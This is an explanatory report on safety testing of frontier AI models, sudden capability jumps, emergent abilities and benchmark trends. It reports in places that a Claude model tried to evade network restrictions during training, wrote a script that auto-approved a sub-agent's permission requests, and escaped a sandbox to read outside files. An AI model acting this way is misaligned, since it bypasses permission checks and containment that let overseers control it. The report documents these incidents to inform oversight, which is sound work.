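# Mandatory safety testing of advanced AI and the problem of sudden capability jumps

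## What do testing, monitoring and a capability jump mean?

Mandatory safety testing of advanced AI requires developers to check whether their most capable models could enable severe harm, such as a major cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. It applies mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached, though each law defines them differently. The practice began as company policy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a published safety policy in 2023, and twelve developers had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California and the European Union have since written parts of the practice into law.

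A test measures one model at one moment. The developer may improve the model a month later or replace it with a much stronger one. People in the field call a sharp rise in ability a capability jump. If one happens after the last test, the developer may be relying on safeguards it chose for a weaker system.

### One model, from training to upgrade

The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model went through every stage at which a model can be tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which sets out the model's abilities and test results, describes most of these stages.

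Development starts with pretraining. The developer trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, until it predicts the text well. The developer periodically saves a copy of the network, called a snapshot, and can test it. Scores at this stage tend to be low because a raw snapshot has had little practice at following instructions or using tools. They can still give warning. For example, signs early in the training of Mythos Preview pointed to very strong general capabilities.

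In post-training, the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. More kinds of test are possible at this stage. Anthropic ran automated biology tests on several snapshots and reported the highest score. It also tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make the released model refuse harmful requests. For slower tests, such as trials in which biologists plan a dangerous project with the model's help, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot because waiting for the final one would have taken too long. It also sampled several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour during training and found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes.

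The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff start working with the model. Anthropic had usually allowed this as soon as a snapshot passed the tests run during training. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour check before internal use. Staff ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including a replay of a week of real coding requests and attempts to make the model steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and internal use began on 24 February.

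The check missed the worst behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only by monitoring the internal use that followed. In one case, an early version of the model started a second copy of itself as an agent, then wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever the second agent asked for permission. Such events appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. That explains much of the failure, because a small group working for a day sees too few outputs, in too few settings, to encounter them.

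Outside groups can also test the model before release, as METR, the research group Epoch AI and government organisations did. Anthropic then gave the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity, six weeks after internal use began. A rule that required testing only before public release would not have covered those six weeks.

Developers upgrade their models after release. On 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for a small group of users, and Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards that pass some questions to a weaker model. Version 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the next upgrade on 9 November. After each upgrade, a tester needs to know what the underlying model can now do and whether the safeguards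 still hold it back. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, answering the first question requires tests of Mythos and answering the second requires tests of Fable, although the two have the same weights.

### Compute, elicitation and thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, and estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, without testing anything. But it is a rough guide to ability, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

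Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without the better methods. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), using three times the compute three times as efficiently increases effective compute ninefold. Gains multiply, so two years of such progress in a single year would be an 81-fold increase. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates actual growth from pretraining alone at more than tenfold a year.

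Nobody can measure effective compute directly. One way to estimate the efficiency part is to find later models that match an earlier model's capability with less training compute and fit a line through them, as Ho and colleagues do in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The estimate depends on what counts as a match, and any definition has to pick a measure of performance, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains. One candidate is loss, the model's error in predicting text, but loss has no direct connection with harm. Tests of particular abilities are more directly related to the risk, but they are harder to carry out and their scores can rise abruptly.

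Test-time compute is the computation a trained model may use on a task. A model can do better, with no change to its weights, when it has longer to reason or can run more experiments. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning research problem with five key insights to rediscover, and it found four. The testers limited the hours available, and therefore the number of experiments, so Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

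Elicitation is the wider effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) or extra compute. A model that refuses every question about viruses will score zero on a virology test, whatever it knows. Testers who use a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse, get a meaningful score, and may get a higher one if they add a search tool. Someone outside the company may later find a better method still. OpenAI therefore regards any single round of elicitation "as a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", in a passage that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces.

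A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. No one can safely test that directly, so developers rely on indicators. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Even so, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and it treats Mythos 5.1 as though it does.

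That caution is a safety margin, the gap between the level at which the developer must act and the level thought dangerous. For example, suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, the test may underestimate its ability by 10 points, and the model may gain another 10 before anyone tests it again. The developer should then act at 60. The margin has to be wider when models improve faster or elicitation is worse, but with a wide margin, safeguards also restrict models that are in fact harmless.

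### Testing, monitoring, auditing and reporting

News reports often fail to distinguish between four duties that a rule can impose on a developer. Testing a model means finding out what it can do, or tends to do, under chosen conditions. The most important kind of test here is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm.

Monitoring means measuring a model's abilities repeatedly, during training, during internal use and after release. The tests must be the same each time, or comparable, to detect change. Developers also use the word for watching how a model behaves in real work, which is how Anthropic found the script that approved its own requests. Company policies include both kinds, and it matters which one a company promises, because scanning a model's outputs for misconduct may reveal little about abilities that no user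 has yet asked it to use.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party, who gives assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An audit can include evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or an organisation, or verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as a training compute figure, or both. The paper recommends that auditors examine a company's security, computing hardware and decision-making as well as its individual models, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

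However, an audit does not have to involve testing a model. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own policy, and the review is meant to "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company with a dangerous model could pass such a review if it had completed the required reports on time.

Incident reporting covers events that have already happened, so it can show that earlier tests missed something but can't prevent the first case. For example, during outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the event low severity and published it.

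Each of the four duties can be voluntary, contractual or legal. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and can rewrite it. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, the first of which dropped a commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Contracts govern much of outside testers' access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually negotiate these contracts one by one, on terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence a test's timing, its scope and whether anyone publishes the result.

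Legal duties bind a company whether it agrees or not, but they can overlap with voluntary commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but lets each company choose most of the content. A single test may also serve both a legal duty and a voluntary policy. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for the Californian and European rules, and its biological-weapons thresholds appear both there and in its voluntary policy. Sometimes a developer acts under no stated duty. Anthropic says its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale did not stem from the requirements of its policy.

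### What counts as a jump, and where jumps come from

A capability jump is a rise in measured ability much larger than the earlier trend predicted, or a rise that happens between two tests. A rise can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other.

To check whether its models are improving faster than before, Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one index. It fits one straight line to its older models' scores and another to its newer models' scores, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the index used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20, the ratio is 2. With Mythos Preview included, the ratio ranged from 1.86, close to a doubling of the pace, to 4.3, depending on where the first line ends and the second begins. The error bars are large, partly because few existing benchmarks are hard enough to measure such a model well.

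A jump can occur between tests even when progress is steady, if the tests are far enough apart. If effective compute grows ninefold a year at a constant rate, it triples between tests held every six months and grows ninefold between annual tests.

Capability jumps have four sources. One is growth during a single training run, when the model's ability rises from one snapshot to the next. Researchers disagree about whether some abilities emerge suddenly during training. Only the developer and anyone it gives access can observe this growth directly.

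Customers and most regulators see only the step from one released model to the next. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, found two of the five insights in the research problem, and Mythos Preview found four. Anthropic had been testing snapshots for some time before it announced Mythos Preview, so the rise may have looked gradual inside the company and abrupt outside it.

New tools or further post-training can make a model more capable after it has passed its tests. A new tool, such as a web browser or a way to run code, can do this without any change to the model's weights. Developers have trouble estimating how much these additions improve a model. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted such improvements in months of calendar time because the company had no metric for their effect. Brundage and colleagues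 warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, partly because of such changes.

The remaining source is a change in the test, which can move a model's score even when the model stays the same. Anthropic recently updated a virology test so that it would work with the reasoning settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which seems right for gaps this small. But anyone who compared Opus 5's old score with a newer model's score on the updated test would have mixed the effect of the update with any difference between the models. Rerunning the older models on the new version, as Anthropic did here, avoids this problem.

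## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

If abilities grow smoothly with scale, developers can test small models to estimate what a larger one will be able to do before they train it. Those tests may miss abilities that appear abruptly. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities do appear this way, and much of the argument is about what to measure.

### The first reports of emergent abilities

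A model's loss, or prediction error, falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters (the network's weights). On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results lie close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude, so developers can estimate an expensive model's loss before they train it.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, contrasted this with how models perform on individual skills. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Among DeepMind's Gopher models, only the largest, which scored 60%, did much better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Some Google models that write programs barely improved as their size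 increased about a hundredfold, but doubling it once more raised their success rate from 6% to 13%.

Loss can fall smoothly while individual skills jump because loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and three-digit addition is a tiny part of that text. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes a more specific explanation. A model learns many separate skills, each of them abruptly, but at different times because some are more common in the data than others. The many small drops in error would then look like a smooth decline over the training run.

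In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the standard definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They argue that nobody could therefore predict such an ability just by extending the trend from the smaller models. On their graphs, performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance.

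One of Wei and colleagues' cases is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and roughly eight times the training compute, so more scale was enough. Wei and colleagues also warn that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better training data may lower it.

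These models are now outdated, and current ones do the same tasks easily. The cause of the steep curves is still in dispute.

### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. A test of addition usually gives credit only if every digit is right. A model can get steadily better at single digits for a long time before it gets many whole answers right.

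Suppose a task has 10 steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability *p* to the 10th power.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all 10 succeed | Average number of failed steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The middle column alone shows a model going from usually failing to usually succeeding, while its reliability on each step has risen from 0.80 to 0.95. For longer tasks, this rise in success comes at a higher reliability per step. With 100 steps, a reliability of 0.95 gives a success rate of 0.6%, and 0.99 gives 37%. These calculations assume that steps are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real steps are not, but they find that the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

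Multiple-choice tests have the same problem, but more severely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a model whose underlying score rises gradually with scale. The test result is 1 if that score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so it jumps from 0 to 1 even though nothing in the model changes suddenly.

Small tests make the problem worse. A model that gets each step right half the time completes all 10 steps in about one of every 1,000 attempts, so it will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions.

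Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by rescoring GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems. When they counted how many symbols had to change to correct each answer, the jumps gave way to smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of them came from two metrics, one for multiple-choice questions and one that requires an exact match. They then produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

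Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned more probability to the right answers as they grew, even while their accuracy stayed near chance. But this did not let anyone predict when accuracy would rise sharply.

Some readers took the scoring argument as reassurance about safety. An article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggested that people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed". The paper itself is more cautious and does not deny that language models can have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists also doubted the paper had ruled them out.

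*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025, since updated), objects that the replacement score can give most of the credit to an answer that is far off. For example, the sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets most of the credit because only one digit is wrong, yet its answer is off by 7,000. The survey adds that accuracy on some of the arithmetic tasks still rose from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model, and that a logarithmic axis makes this rise look gradual.

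The ten-step formula predicts exactly that rise, so it doesn't refute the scoring argument. But risk can still rise abruptly while ability grows smoothly, because harm may also depend on completing every step. An attacker who must get through 10 stages to reach a company's data gains little from completing nine. If a model's reliability at each stage goes from 0.80 to 0.95, a plan that used to fail nine times in ten now works six times in ten.

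How abruptly a dangerous ability appears depends on the task. If each step has a reliability of 0.80, an attacker who can try the whole plan 10 times, with independent results, has a 68% chance of at least one success. The plan would also become dangerous earlier if a skilled person repaired the failed steps. But if a single failure alerts the defenders, the attacker gets only one attempt and the table applies unchanged. In all these cases, testers learn more if they score the separate steps as well as the final result, because the steps can improve visibly while complete success is still rare.

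### Forecasting emergent skills from weaker models

If many of the jumps reflect smooth underlying improvement, they should be predictable. The usual method is to train a few models of the same family at different sizes and extend the trend to larger ones. This is expensive and often yields only three to five data points, too few to distinguish a steep but smooth rise from a sudden jump.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses existing models instead of training new ones. It draws on the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so the paper compresses each model's scores into three numbers, which roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming. These account for about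 97% of the variation in the scores, and the first alone accounts for nearly 80%.

They then used a weighted sum of the three numbers, *x*, to predict the success rate on the skill they wanted to forecast. The predicted rate is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which gives an S-shaped curve. When *x* is −4 the success rate is 2%, at −2 it is 12%, at 0 it is 50% and at 2 it is 88%. Equal increases in *x* therefore produce a small gain at first and then much larger ones. Success rates only slightly above zero can already help to estimate where the steep part of the curve begins.

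Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and used it to predict how 30 stronger ones would perform on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were accurate, and much more accurate than predictions from training compute alone, because some model families get far more ability from the same compute than others. They published their formulas in advance in May 2024, and the forecasts held for 20 models collected by September, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which was much larger than any model used to fit the curve.

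This is strong evidence that some supposedly unpredictable skills were predictable, but the method needs test scores from a model that already exists. It uses a strong model's own scores on the standard tests to predict how well that model will unscramble words. For a model that hasn't been trained yet, a developer would first have to estimate the three numbers from the planned compute. That works well within a model family, where general ability rises in line with the logarithm of compute, but a new training method could change the relationship.

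On the arithmetic tasks, many of the "weaker" models were already near perfect at the usual cutoff, so Ruan and colleagues lowered it to a quarter of its normal value and removed a mathematics test from the inputs. These changes made the forecast harder, but the researchers could choose a sensible cutoff only because they knew roughly where the rise occurred. All four tasks were also well known beforehand. Researchers can't fit a useful curve to a skill that no one has thought to test, or to one on which every weaker model scores zero.

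Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict, a problem that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced to the probabilities models assign to wrong answers in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to the correct option out of four. If the other three get 20% each, the model chooses correctly. If one of them gets 45%, it chooses wrongly, even though the correct option still has 40%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how probability shifts among the wrong options.

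### Gradual change inside the network

Researchers should check more than the scoring method before calling an ability emergent. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the claim should also hold with different prompts and on different subsets of the test, and a mechanism inside the model should explain it.

Berti and colleagues describe studies that illustrate two of these checks. Lu and colleagues tested older models on 22 tasks and found that nearly all the apparent emergent abilities disappeared when the prompt contained no worked examples. Wu and Lo divided test questions by difficulty. As models grew, their results on hard questions got worse and then better, while their results on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends cancelled out for a while, so the overall score looked flat until both turned upward. Someone who plotted the two groups separately could have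 predicted the rise.

Researchers have got furthest in their search for mechanisms by studying small networks. They train a network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network soon memorises the answers to every training example, but for a long time it does hardly better than chance on new sums. Then its accuracy on new sums rises sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. All-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the jump, because the network's loss on new sums, a continuous measure, also drops sharply.

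Barez and colleagues recount how Nanda and colleagues examined the internals of such a network in 2023 and found that it had learned to do the sums with trigonometric identities. This let them define progress measures, quantities computed from the network's internals that change continuously as a mechanism forms. They applied the measures to earlier snapshots of the network and found that the general method had been developing throughout the long plateau. Accuracy jumped when the method was complete and the network lost its memorised answers.

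Something similar happens in at least a few cases in language models. These models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words in a text. In one study, attention patterns that follow grammatical structure formed before the model's scores on a grammar test improved. In another, the circuits that recall facts formed while the model's factual knowledge seemed to have stopped growing.

A developer who could track such measures during training might get a warning before the results of any behavioural test changed. But Nanda and colleagues found their measures by studying a fully trained network whose new ability they already understood. Grokking experiments also use much smaller datasets than language models do and go over the data many more times. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to language models.

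### What repeated training runs have added

Until recently, most people drew scaling curves from a single training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, keeping everything else the same. A seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

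At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the task and a group that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually as the models got larger. Suppose it rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next. The most common result then changes from failure to success, and a researcher with one run at each size could easily see a dramatic jump, while another using different seeds might see a smooth line.

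Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single digit, so strict scoring did not cause the split. Highly successful runs did, however, appear abruptly once the networks had three layers, well before most runs succeeded. A developer who trained a single model of that size would probably have concluded that the skill was out of reach.

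They found a similar split in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset part of its final layers in 80 different random ways and trained each version further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions could not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all managed it. Answering in this format is a modest skill, and resetting a few layers differs from training a model from scratch, which would have cost too much to repeat 80 times.

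*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines complete training runs of Pythia, a set of open models with many saved checkpoints. It covers five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 10 random seeds for each size. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability that a model gave to the correct next number stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump varied from seed to seed. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, while all 10 runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

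To test the cause, the researchers took the attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the leap and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This alone recovered most of the improvement, so learning which parts of the text to attend to seems to have been the bottleneck.

These results are hard to explain by scoring alone, because *p* itself jumps in the Pythia models, whereas in the ten-step example *p* rises smoothly and only the success rate of the whole task rises steeply. But these Pythia models are tiny by current standards, and the jump happens while a single model is being trained. The original dispute was about differences between models of different sizes.

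Other studies also report abrupt changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and found that scores on two large exams began to rise sharply once loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) agrees that continuous internal measures are needed but still reports discontinuous behaviour. Berti and colleagues also describe experiments in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Learning began abruptly above that share, and the transition appeared in the loss itself. The critical share was lower for larger models.

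Sun and Wang (2025), also covered in Berti and colleagues' survey, analysed more than 5,700 models on 12 well-known benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. This is the best recent evidence for gradual growth, but it need not contradict the other findings. A broad benchmark combines many skills, and a large collection of models comes from many training runs, so jumps in single skills at different times would average out. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, which seems right.

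Researchers also disagree about what "emergence" means. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that no performance curve, smooth or steep, can establish it, and Berti and colleagues adopt their argument. They want evidence that the network has reorganised itself around a simpler internal mechanism. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also thinks the debate over metrics misses the point, but he considers the emergence genuine, as in physics or biology. A developer choosing safeguards can leave this question open, because a dangerous skill that arrives unexpectedly is a problem under either definition.

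### How far ahead can anyone predict?

Forecasts work best for a known skill that is measured in a graded way and that weaker models already have to a slight degree. Fine-tuning can help forecasts look further ahead. Snell and colleagues (2024, summarised by Barez and colleagues) trained small models on a skill, which made it appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They measured how this shift depended on the amount of extra training, then used the pattern to predict when the skill would appear without extra training. The method worked for models with up to four times as much compute.

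Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models is growing about fivefold a year. If that continues, a fourfold increase will take only roughly 10 months, or less if better training methods are counted too. A developer that moves to a much larger model in one step could go beyond the range in which anyone has tested the method.

Loss is a less dependable guide to a model's abilities than it once appeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found that models with the same loss tend to perform alike, whatever their size. Berti and colleagues describe an exception found by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who trained two copies of the same Llama 2 model further, one only on text in a new language and the other on a mixture that included 20% English. The copies ended up with almost the same loss on text in the new language, but their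 accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points, a difference that a developer watching only the loss would have missed. In Basque, the copy that had seen English jumped by eight points early in this training, while the other never made a similar jump.

Chance also limits how well abilities can be forecast. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that abilities usually arise at similar stages in training runs with different random seeds, although a few runs differ substantially. The effect of chance is therefore real but probably not overwhelming. A company that trains its largest model once sees only one of the possible outcomes, so a forecast for that model should be a probability. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting separately how likely a run is to acquire the skill and how well a successful run will perform. Several small runs with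 different seeds would help with both predictions, since one failure among them is only weak evidence about the next larger model.

Signals from inside the network might eventually give earlier warning, but almost all the evidence for them is retrospective. Researchers start with an ability that has already appeared, find the mechanism behind it and trace that mechanism back through saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues report that forecasting, in which someone commits to a prediction before seeing the outcome, remains underdeveloped for the abilities that matter most to safety. Ruan and colleagues did make predictions in advance, but only for tasks on which people had been scoring models for years. To find out whether a new model has a new dangerous skill, a developer still has to test that model.

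## How large have the jumps between recent models been?

Testers can compare a new model's scores with the trend among earlier models. On broad measures, the best models have improved along a steep but fairly straight line since late 2024. The clearest departures from trend in 2026 are narrower: Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws, and a sudden fall in the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models.

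### Measuring a gap in months

Any single benchmark soon becomes too easy to separate the best models, so researchers combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines them using item response theory, a method from educational testing. For mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a version in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ−*b*))), where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the scores together gives each model one number, even when the models were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

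A line through the models that set a record when they came out shows the trend. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A model's lead in months is its height above the line divided by the monthly rise, about 1.2 points. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, when the line stood at 160.1, so it was a little over a month ahead. Claude Fable 5 was about two weeks ahead in June. Including both models in the fit shrinks their leads slightly, but the leads are well within the normal scatter anyway. In June, a new record-setter would have had to be more than four months ahead to fall outside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval.

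When the rate of progress changes, the same jump can equal different numbers of months. In September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models started almost 5 points above the line for older models, which had been rising by 6 points a year. That jump equals about nine months of progress at the old rate and about four at the new one.

The arrival of reasoning models is the best-documented break in trend. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later models. On three of the measures, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that growth in the index sped up by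 90% in April 2024.

### How the choice of benchmark, start date and compute changes the answer

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It requires models to write working machine-learning code in five attempts, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at these constraints, though it also had only about a year of earlier data with which to detect a change in trend. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other areas may have been slower.

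Single tests can disagree even about the same pair of models. Anthropic reported these results on three of its AI research tasks:

| Task | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speeding up language-model training | 16.5 times | 34 times | 51.9 times |
| Reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
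| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% |

Mythos Preview looks like a large jump on the robot task, where progress had nearly stalled. On the training task, it raised the result by only about half, whereas the previous upgrade had doubled it.

The start date matters most for the task-length trend. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised figures, the original estimate was that the horizon doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. METR suspected that progress had sped up in 2024 but had data on only six models. With more models, the estimated doubling time since 2024 was about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

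Suppose the best model can do one-hour tasks today and ten-hour tasks in a year. The new model would be 11 months ahead of schedule according to the 7-month trend, but on schedule according to the trend since 2024.

The best current figure for the doubling time is about 3.5 months, but it comes from models released by the end of 2025. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A longer horizon also doesn't translate directly into useful work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written software fixes that pass a standard automated test.

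Differences in compute also make the 2024 break in the trend harder to interpret. Reasoning models use more computation on each answer, and Epoch AI points out that this change arrived within a few months of heavier reinforcement learning. Comparisons between a reasoning model and its predecessor therefore reflect differences in compute per answer as well as differences between the models themselves, and the trend data can't separate the two effects.

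### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of its cyber skills. In the company's tests, the model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Because the same skill can be used to repair software or to attack it, Anthropic first gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

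Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests and was released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and exploiting a known one as separate skills, both of which an attacker needs.

For exploitation, it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and drew a trend line from early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview was therefore very probably ahead of trend, but how far ahead is much less certain, and its interval overlaps with GPT-5.5's.

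Epoch AI found two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some testers had used an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Both models also scored close to the maximum on many of the first tests. Harder tests then came out, including ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, it scores how much control over the program a model gains, on a ladder of 16 capabilities.

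The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) saw the clearest difference in simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model has to chain many steps together. Mythos Preview completed one such attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all 10. Epoch AI left that result out of its index because it didn't have the average number of steps completed, so the index may understate Mythos Preview's lead. UK AISI's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calls the model a step up at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly.

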